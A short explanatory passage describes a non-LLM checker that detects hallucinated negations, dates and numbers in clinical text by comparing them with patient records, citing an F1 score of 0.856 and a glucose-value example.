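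Programs can do part of the checking when the input is structured. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* describes a checker from 2025 that compares negations, dates and numbers in a clinical text with the patient's record, without using a language model. It detected hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.856 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It therefore misses some errors or raises some false alarms, but fatigue doesn't affect it, and a simple comparison can find errors such as a glucose of 196 where the record has 96.
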